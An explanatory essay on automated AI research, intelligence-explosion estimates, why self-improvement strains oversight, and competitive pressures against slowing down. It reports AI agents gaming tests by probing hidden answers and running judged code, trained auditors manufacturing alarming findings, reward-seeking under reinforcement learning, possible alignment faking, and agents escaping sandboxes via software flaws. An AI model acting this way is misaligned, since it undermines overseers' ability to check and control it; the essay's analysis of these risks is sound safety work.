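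Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, rely on an analysis of three subfields of AI that gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. They stress that the data are limited and the assumptions simplified.

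A single r may also be too simple, because it assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which supplies more AI labour for the tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of tasks it can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both are above 1. Data on recent progress give a central estimate of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

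An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure is not a forecast, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models. How the result varies with the rate of efficiency progress is more informative. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and people would learn more about the prospect of an explosion from measuring it better than from everything else in the model combined.

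### Computing power as a limit

Besides ideas, AI researchers need chips to run experiments, so a million of them sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. Economists use a parameter, ρ, to describe how well one input can replace another. When ρ is negative, adding labour eventually stops helping unless computing power grows too. If labour and computing power have equal weight, unlimited labour can speed up research by a factor of at most 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this factor is 32, which matches the limit of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. At ρ = −1 it is only 2.

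A limit on computing power could prevent a runaway explosion but still allow a very large speed-up, or it could prevent almost any speed-up. The data do not yet show which. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far research labour can substitute for computing power. As Chan and colleagues summarise the evidence, a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but remains possible if small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Researchers can already make some such predictions, but many ideas that look good in a small model fail in a large one.

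Interviews suggest that computing power may be a weaker limit on progress. Forethought reports that AI researchers interviewed by the *AI 2027* team thought they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. They were guessing about a situation they had not experienced, and the effect of losing computing power may not be a good guide to the effect of gaining labour.

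Epoch AI, in an essay on software progress, raises another problem that could undermine the estimates of r themselves. Some software improvements help much more when models are large. In one set of experiments, switching from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6.3 times more efficient at one scale and 26 times more efficient with thirty times as much computing power. Two innovations of this sort accounted for most of the measured gain between the old networks and modern ones. If companies got much of their software progress by building bigger models, then estimates from past data overstate the contribution of research effort, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than predicted.

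This is probably the most serious technical objection, but it has weaknesses. The experiments used tiny models, and, as the essay points out, the researchers extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude of computing power. Capabilities also improved during the previous year without much growth in the computing power used for training, which suggests that better data mattered more. AI researchers might be able to keep producing better data and training exercises on the chips they already have.

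Training time is another constraint, because a large run can take three months or more and faster thinking does not shorten it. Developers could reduce the delay by training an existing model further instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much the model would improve.

### Forecasts and the sceptics' case

Most forecasts from inside the industry are for 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. They think people should take the possibility of full automation within a few years seriously, which is a weaker claim than expecting it.

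These dates rely heavily on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete half the time. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), that length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. Reaching three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, would require another 5.4 doublings. That would take a little under two years if the length keeps doubling every four months, as it has recently, but more than three years at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months. Completing well-specified software tasks half the time is also much easier than running a research programme.

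Other forecasts are more cautious. FutureSearch gave a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its own two thresholds for automated AI research by the end of 2027. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had not reached either threshold. In 2023, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. That question also covers physical work, so the date is not directly comparable with forecasts about AI research. Forecasts from that period have also generally proved too slow.

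Sceptics can accept every figure the companies have published and still object to what was tested. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the tests behind the excitement cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. Progress on those tasks may be weak evidence of progress in choosing worthwhile questions or abandoning bad ones. If that judgement does not improve with more training, people remain the bottleneck, because the steps that AI cannot speed up limit the pace of the whole process (Amdahl's law).

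Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, each person could direct far more work than before. This is a convincing argument that research will get faster, even without a breakthrough. It does not show that AI will be able to build its successors without people, because that would need the judgement that the independent tests found lacking.

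The more technical sceptics doubt that the loop would last, even with AI doing all the research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that a software explosion would probably run out after about a tenfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's essay also leans against an explosion, because its author expects computing power to be a strong limit. But the author is sure that automating AI research would speed up progress, and sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

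## Why would self-improvement make oversight harder?

Automated AI research could weaken oversight long before AI can build its successors alone, because most of the proposed ways it could do so require only that AI does more of the work and does it faster. The evidence for them is uneven. For example, human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, but the concern that models will pass flaws on to their successors rests mostly on small experiments and mathematics. AI could also speed up the checking, and experiments in 2026 gave some evidence that it can speed up safety research.

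### Less time for each check

Suppose a full safety check takes six weeks and a new version arrives every four. If one team checks the versions in order, each waits two weeks longer than the one before. The 13th version, which arrives after a year, waits 24 weeks for its check to start, and by then six newer versions have arrived. The team could catch up by leaving out tests, but then each check would be less useful.

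A second team would clear the queue, but every check would still finish two weeks after the next version appeared. If the version being checked had written code or chosen training data for the next one, a flaw the team found in week six could already be in that next version.

There is little public evidence on how long full checks take. OpenAI's staff needed about seven weeks to understand what their agents were doing in the summer of 2026, although better monitoring would have shortened that.

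The best reply is that developers have no technical need to start the next version before they have checked the last. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between failing to understand AI systems, which may reflect the limits of science, and building them faster than anyone can check them, which they call a choice. Developers could also save time by checking only what has changed. That works well for ordinary software but less well for a trained model, because extra training meant to change one behaviour can change others.

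### More work than people can review

Anthropic's engineers now merge code faster than people can comfortably review it, and an AI reviewer reads every proposed change first. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on its old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a real gain, because its engineers had missed those bugs. But the reviewer would have let through the other two thirds, which were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

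People could instead read a random sample of the changes, but they would catch repeated problems much more reliably than isolated ones. If reviewers read one change in eight and always recognise a harmful one, they have a 12.5% chance of catching a harmful change that occurs once, such as one that disables a monitor. If the same kind of harmful change occurs 30 times, they have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.875^30) of catching at least one.

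Reviewers can also check results rather than the work itself. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. People could see that the errors had almost disappeared without spending years reading the fixes. But an error count covers only the errors that people thought to count, so it could not show whether the fixes had introduced a different problem.

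### Flaws that pass to the next generation

A model that writes training data, grades answers or chooses experiments for its successor could pass on its own flaws. If each generation independently had a 0.98 probability of keeping the intended values, the probability that all twenty generations would keep them would be 0.98^20, or about 0.67. The 0.98 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure.

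The calculation assumes that success in one generation is independent of success in the next, and that lost values never return. Both could easily be wrong, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Assumption | Chance that the 20th generation has the intended values |
|---|---|
| Each generation keeps them with probability 0.98, independently | 67% |
| The training method works for every generation (98%) or fails at the start (2%) | 98% |
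| The chance of keeping them starts at 98% and falls by half a percentage point each generation | 24% |
| Each generation keeps them with probability 0.98, and developers have a 50% chance of repairing a flaw at each later generation | 96% |

The risk could be lower than independence implies if developers use the same method each time, because a method that has worked on several generations will probably work on the next. It could be higher if models become harder to check as they improve, or if a flawed model does a worse job of training its successor. Repairing flaws makes a large difference, but developers can repair only the flaws they notice.

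Some experimental evidence suggests that models can pass on traits in ways people would not notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists picked up the same trait, although the lists did not mention it. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect did not generally appear when the two models came from different base models, so it is a bigger concern for a company that uses each model to train closely related ones.

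Training can also push every generation in the same direction. On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls the framework Trait Selection Decomposition. It lets researchers measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several models and training set-ups.

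The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

A simple example, which is not from the framework, shows why. Suppose a behavior starts in 1% of a model's attempts, and each training round that rewards it raises its odds by 5%. After 100 rounds in one environment, reward-seeking and a trick that works only in that environment would each appear in about 57% of attempts. If the 100 rounds are instead spread over 100 environments, the trick is rewarded in only one round and stays at about 1%, while reward-seeking is rewarded in every round and still reaches 57%. This assumes that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

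In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even when it started out very rare. Self-improvement could increase that variety because automated researchers could easily produce new training environments. Developers have a good reason to want variety, since it makes models more capable, and each generation of models would then face the same pressure toward reward-seeking.

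The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of o3 from a single training run sided more with their grader than earlier ones. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seekers.

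Good traits can spread too. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a realistic reinforcement learning run. The model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction, and it improved on dozens of other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. This happened even when the extra training covered only one domain. The model was also harder to steer towards harm.

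These results are consistent with each other if the traits that spread are the ones training rewards. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses mathematics and experiments on small networks to conclude that, when people copy and select agents by their behaviour, selection favours good conduct only as far as the environment rewards it. An automated laboratory could therefore make its models steadily better or steadily worse, depending on how well its scores reflect what people want.

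### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

When people cannot review everything, they can ask other AI systems to do it. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both. If they miss the same faults, 10% will get past both, and adding more reviewers that miss those same faults will not help.

AI systems built from the same model tend to think alike. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on one research problem. Unless the researchers gave each copy a different starting point, the copies soon settled on a few similar ideas. This is evidence about ideas rather than mistakes, but reviewers who approach a problem the same way seem likely to overlook the same things.

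Some of the evidence that AI research is going well already depends on AI judges. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude decided which sessions counted as successes. Anthropic also says its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago. That supports the figure, but staff would also step in less if they had come to trust Claude more.

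AI reviewers can also learn to please whoever scores them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate models with hidden behaviours. It learned to manufacture alarming results when they rewarded it for finding worrying behaviour, and to state conclusions it had not established when they rewarded it for naming the hidden behaviour correctly.

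Training the small auditor worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half the training cases were models with nothing hidden to find. With both changes, the auditor matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall, scored higher on audit quality (72.7 versus 68.0), and rarely raised false alarms.

This is the best answer to the problem of shared blind spots, because it means a checker need not be as capable as the model it checks. Developers could train several different auditors from older or unrelated models that they understand better. But researchers had planted the hidden behaviours in these experiments, and Rosu and Wang cite another study in which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed on models hardened against them.

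Automated laboratories will also use teams of agents, which are harder to judge than single agents. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. An auditor that tested each agent alone could miss this drop in alignment.

### Safeguards designed for earlier models

Evaluators usually design tests around the abilities and failures of models they have already seen. A more capable successor may find those tests too easy or fail in a way nobody thought to test. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours. Anthropic quotes METR as calling this "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. When a model's ability exceeds what a test can measure, evaluators learn that the model has passed a certain level but not how far beyond that level it is.

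Models could also become better at recognising tests. OpenAI says that future models with more of this awareness might pretend to be aligned during training or get around oversight inside the company that built them.

In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research moved the study of how training shapes behaviour ahead of evaluations, partly because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The framework for the spread of traits is part of that newer programme.

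Wen and colleagues had a small version of the same problem. They tried hard to make their research task resistant to cheating, but the agents found ways to cheat that the researchers hadn't predicted. Agents worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. On a programming task, they ran the code they were supposed to be judging to get the answer. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting how often agents could submit answers helped only when the limit was impractically strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

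Some safeguards stay effective longer because they do not depend on predicting what a model will try. For example, an agent on a computer with no network connection will find it hard to escape over the internet, however clever it is. Developers can also write new tests for each generation of models, with help from AI. But someone has to judge whether those tests are good, which takes time and knowledge of the field.

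### People who lose practice

People who stop doing a job may lose the ability to judge whether somebody else has done it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Automation leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong, but it removes the daily practice that both tasks require.

There is some evidence of this from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help them find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop.

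The evidence about AI research itself is a few remarks by Anthropic staff. In May 2026, one employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". Some people were asking colleagues for help less often because Claude was faster. Staff learn what others are doing partly through these informal requests, so oversight may suffer if the requests disappear.

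Programmers have given up skills before without losing control of their programs. Most cannot read the machine instructions that their code turns into, and they manage because the compiler that translates it is extremely reliable. An AI agent is not yet that reliable, and it makes choices that a compiler never has to make. A better reply to the concern about lost skills is that developers could deliberately keep their staff in practice, as airlines do with pilots, though work would be slower for part of the time.

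### Can AI speed up safety research?

If AI makes safety research faster as well, the people overseeing it might keep up. The best evidence comes from the April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, who chose a problem that resembles human oversight of superhuman AI. A weak model acts as the teacher and labels training examples, with many mistakes. A stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers want the student to reach the level it would have reached with correct labels, and they measure how much of the gap it closes:

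Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels would score 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. Both models were small. The teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student had about 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

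Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had more working time than the people, so the comparison is better evidence of what a developer can buy than of whether Claude does better research per hour.

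The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not seen, though unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports scores of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for programming. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects this was because it had tried only one idea, with a simple scoring method.

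A follow-up in August did better on a production model. Anthropic asked Claude to find ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and privacy violations. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's score and a perfect score on public tests. They also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

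Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the full process, closed 72%. The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples. So by these measures, a weaker model made a stronger one much better behaved, which is what people would want from an AI that helps align its successors.

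This largely answers the complaint that automated safety research works only on toy models. However, Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can weaken alignment. The tests also covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because the model's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning. In later models, such attempts may not be as easy to detect this way.

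In both experiments, people had supplied the score before the agents started. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing good tests. For now, they find the agents' ideas much quicker to understand and check than to invent. But they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify, which Anthropic calls "alien science". Training the agents to explain themselves clearly might help, although an AI that learns to sound clear may still be wrong.

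Supporters of faster development can also point out that past advances in safety came from advances in AI. Pachocki's examples are training models on human feedback, which made the early chatbots usable, and reading the chain of thought, which became possible only when models began to reason in writing. Favaro and Clark suggest that well-aligned models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not solve the alignment problem, but this is reassuring only if people can tell that the models are well aligned.

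### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checked proof could reduce the need to trust an AI's work. A small program confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the ones before, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. A person has to trust the checking program and understand the statement being proved, but need not read the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer than the statement.

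Engineers have long been able to prove facts about software this way, but it took an enormous amount of work. The first full verification of seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. AI can now do much of this work, so developers could ask an agent to deliver a proof along with its code. If the proof failed, they could reject the code without finding out what was wrong with it.

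Proofs would help most with the systems that contain and monitor AI. OpenAI's agents escaped by combining unknown flaws in the software around their sandbox, and proofs could rule out many such flaws. A proof also stays valid when a more capable model arrives, provided its assumptions still hold. Those assumptions can fail through simple human error. In Anthropic's incidents, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake, and a proof about the sandbox's code would not have helped unless it also covered how the sandbox was set up.

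Proof is much less useful for the model itself. A proof needs an exact statement, and nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive people" as a mathematical claim about billions of parameters. Developers could therefore contain a model very well and still not know whether it would deceive people. They would also have to loosen the containment to some extent, because an agent that cannot affect anything outside it is of little use.

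### Whether checking can keep pace

All these mechanisms become less serious if checking speeds up as much as building does. Suppose a model takes 12 weeks to build and six to check, and AI then makes building ten times faster, so a new model takes 1.2 weeks. If AI also makes five of the six weeks of checking ten times faster, but the last week is human judgement that cannot be rushed, a check takes 1.5 weeks. Checking is then four times faster than before, but it has gone from taking half as long as building to taking longer.

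Checking might keep up, however, if building a model also depends on slow human judgement, as the independent tests of AI research suggest it does today, because people would then limit the speed of both. The danger is greatest if AI learns to make the judgements needed to build a model before it can make, or be trusted to make, those needed to check one.

There is some reason to expect that order. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Much of the work of building a model has a clear score, such as how fast the training code runs. Anthropic says alignment research more often involves "fuzzier" problems. Developers can narrow the gap by making more safety questions measurable, as the August experiment did, but only if the measurements remain reliable when agents try hard to score well on them.

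Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring, but that will be true only of developers who are willing to wait until they can trust it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. If checking took longer, the company would have to slow development to match or start building on a model that nobody had finished checking.

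## Why is it hard for one company or country to slow down alone?

A developer that slows down alone gives up revenue and perhaps its place at the frontier, while its rivals can keep creating the risk it wanted to avoid. Each developer therefore has a reason to race even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. But that reason is weaker than executives sometimes suggest. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work at least twice in 2026 without waiting for others, and by November it was back near the frontier.

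### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. For each outcome, the first number is how good it is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rival AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, and score the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Martin thinks the companies see their own situation this way (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Council on Foreign Relations).

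But this table leaves out loss of control, which would hurt both companies. Suppose that if either company races, each company's expected payoff falls by 2, because one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a disaster.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by slowing if B slows (3 rather than 2), but still by racing if B races (0 rather than −1). A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. If the shared loss is d, slowing is better when that probability is above 1/d, which is 50% for a loss of 2 and 25% for a loss of 4. If the loss is below 1, racing is always better for A.

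Two companies can agree about everything else and still act differently because one thinks the risk is small. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies that develop AI unsafely each earn 2.0 per round, while two that develop it safely each earn 1.0. The only downside of unsafe development is a risk that builds up over time, so a company that ignored the risk would see no dilemma.

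Restraint is also easier if the companies face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other chose. For example, each round of the game in the first table could last a month, with each company valuing next month 90% as much as this one. Both slow down at first, but if either sees the other cheat, it races from then on. A cheat gets 4 a month instead of 3 until the other company notices, and 2 instead of 3 afterwards. It comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for at least seven months.

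If companies value next month only 80% as much as this one, being able to hide cheating for four months is enough to make breaking an agreement to slow down worthwhile. A company might discount the future that heavily if it expected a short lead in self-improving AI to settle the race for good. In that case, self-improvement would make an agreement harder to keep as well as more necessary.

### Trust and transparency between rivals

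In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Drew Fudenberg, an economist at MIT, and Andrew Koh of Columbia ask what it would take to get one.

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how advanced the leader is, and it comes from developing the technology rather than using it. If both firms stop, they keep earning money from what they have already built and face no further risk.

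If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, the race ends at or before the point where the proportional gain in profit from advancing alone falls to the rate of disaster. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

The result changes if news travels slowly. A firm that stops first then loses ground to a rival that is still racing, and still faces the danger the rival creates. Fudenberg and Koh work out how fast news must travel for stopping first to be worthwhile in a simple case:

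Minimum rate of news = rα / (λ − α + β)

Here r is how heavily the firms discount the future, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress, and λ is the rate of disaster. In the paper's example, r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, so the minimum rate is 1/15, or an average delay of 15 units of time. If news takes longer than that on average, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

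Fifteen units is a long delay, since disaster in this example arrives after one unit of racing on average. The rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing the stop before disaster. Stopping is still worthwhile because the firms have so much profit to lose. If the risk of disaster were lower, the rival would have to notice sooner for stopping to be worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be facing a rival that will never stop. If trust is too low, both firms race to disaster. In the same example, no amount of transparency helps if a firm thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival is rational. This minimum also depends on the danger, and would be about 13% if the rate of disaster were 0.6 instead of 1.

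More transparency can even make things worse for a while. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | The firms may stop together at an agreed time, or race forever |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units | The firms race forever |
| Less than about 0.6 units | Stopping first is worthwhile |

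If firms learn whether a rival has stopped only after a moderate delay, each is tempted to keep racing at the agreed time and stop only once it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. A shorter delay removes the problem because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

Clark, in *Import AI 468*, concludes from the paper that a slowdown will need ways for companies to share information and for others to check it, much as nuclear arms control did. This is reasonable, but judging by the table, partial monitoring may not be enough. The model also makes an agreement look simpler than it would be. There are more than two frontier developers, they disagree about the risk, and a company that stops can start again.

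A second paper by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research, so a pause does not remove the danger immediately. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they slow to the pace of safety research even without a government requiring it. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

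These firms care only about their own profits, so they may accept a great deal of risk. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race and 5% when they keep to the pace of safety research. By the paper's formula, both firms are better off slowing down only if the annual disaster rate from racing is above about 5%. Most people outside the firms would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower rate.

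The paper also finds that restraint is harder if firms can hide their progress until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This concern is realistic because the leading companies have stronger models than they have released.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to separate two reasons that laboratories race. They compete for a prize, and each bears only part of the risk it creates. In the paper's calibrated model, removing the contest reduces the probability of catastrophe to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each laboratory take account of all the risk it adds reduces it only to 33%. If the model is roughly right, reducing what the winner stands to gain will lower the risk more than persuading executives that the danger is real.

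### Investors and release schedules

In September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Martin thinks the likely market reaction gives even executives who sincerely want to slow down a strong incentive not to. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after Amodei's essay. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so many people who have never bought shares in a frontier developer could lose money if AI development slowed.

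Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, but Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, which the Associated Press described as the biggest share listing ever. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not enough to postpone the sale. Anthropic now has shareholders who paid for rapid growth, although the listing does not show that Amodei's concern is insincere.

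Spending on data centres also makes it harder to slow down, because a company that has committed to buying chips must pay for them whether or not it trains a new model. During a pause in training, it can still get some value from the chips by using them to serve customers or do safety research.

Rivals also release models quickly. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported in November that Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. A company that spends an extra two months on a safety check may fall several models behind.

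### Competition with China

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the government's case against falling behind. In June, Seth (2026) reported his view that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead. In September, Bessent said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

That claim is about how bad it would be to lose the race. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued in August that China would not slow down. He wrote that an American regulator would handicap the United States relative to China, "which will not adopt the same constraints", Fortune (2026) reported.

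Bessent's and Sacks's claims both favour racing, but for different reasons. In the second table, a country that slows while the other races gets −1, and it should slow if it is at least 50% confident that the other will too. If being overtaken is worth −5 instead, it needs to be at least 83% confident. Somebody who agrees with Bessent could therefore reject a slowdown even if they think China would probably join. Those who agree with Sacks would reject it because they think the chance of China joining is close to zero.

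Bessent is open to some cooperation despite the rivalry. Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi had already agreed in September on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but Trump said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing warnings and test methods is useful and could build some trust, but it does not require either government to slow AI development.

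Chinese officials and developers have expressed both caution about advanced AI and ambition to build it. Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that the world urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development with security, and he proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Two months later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the company's ultimate goal. In October 2026, when China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, its commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported.

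At least one Chinese developer has given up some capability for safety. Moonshot said in October that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot published the model's weights two weeks later and could not withdraw the model after that.

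It is unclear from these statements whether China would accept a verified slowdown. It may well refuse, but Sacks's prediction is untested, and it is hard to test while the US government shows so little interest in restraining its own companies.

### Competition law

American competition law makes it harder for companies to slow down together, though it does not stop any of them from slowing down alone. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which might include an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly. Amodei asked the government in September to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. OpenAI's head of policy said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026,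 *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

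The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The executives made no specific promises about pace, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show an agreement. A detailed pact that could actually slow development would be easier to challenge in court.

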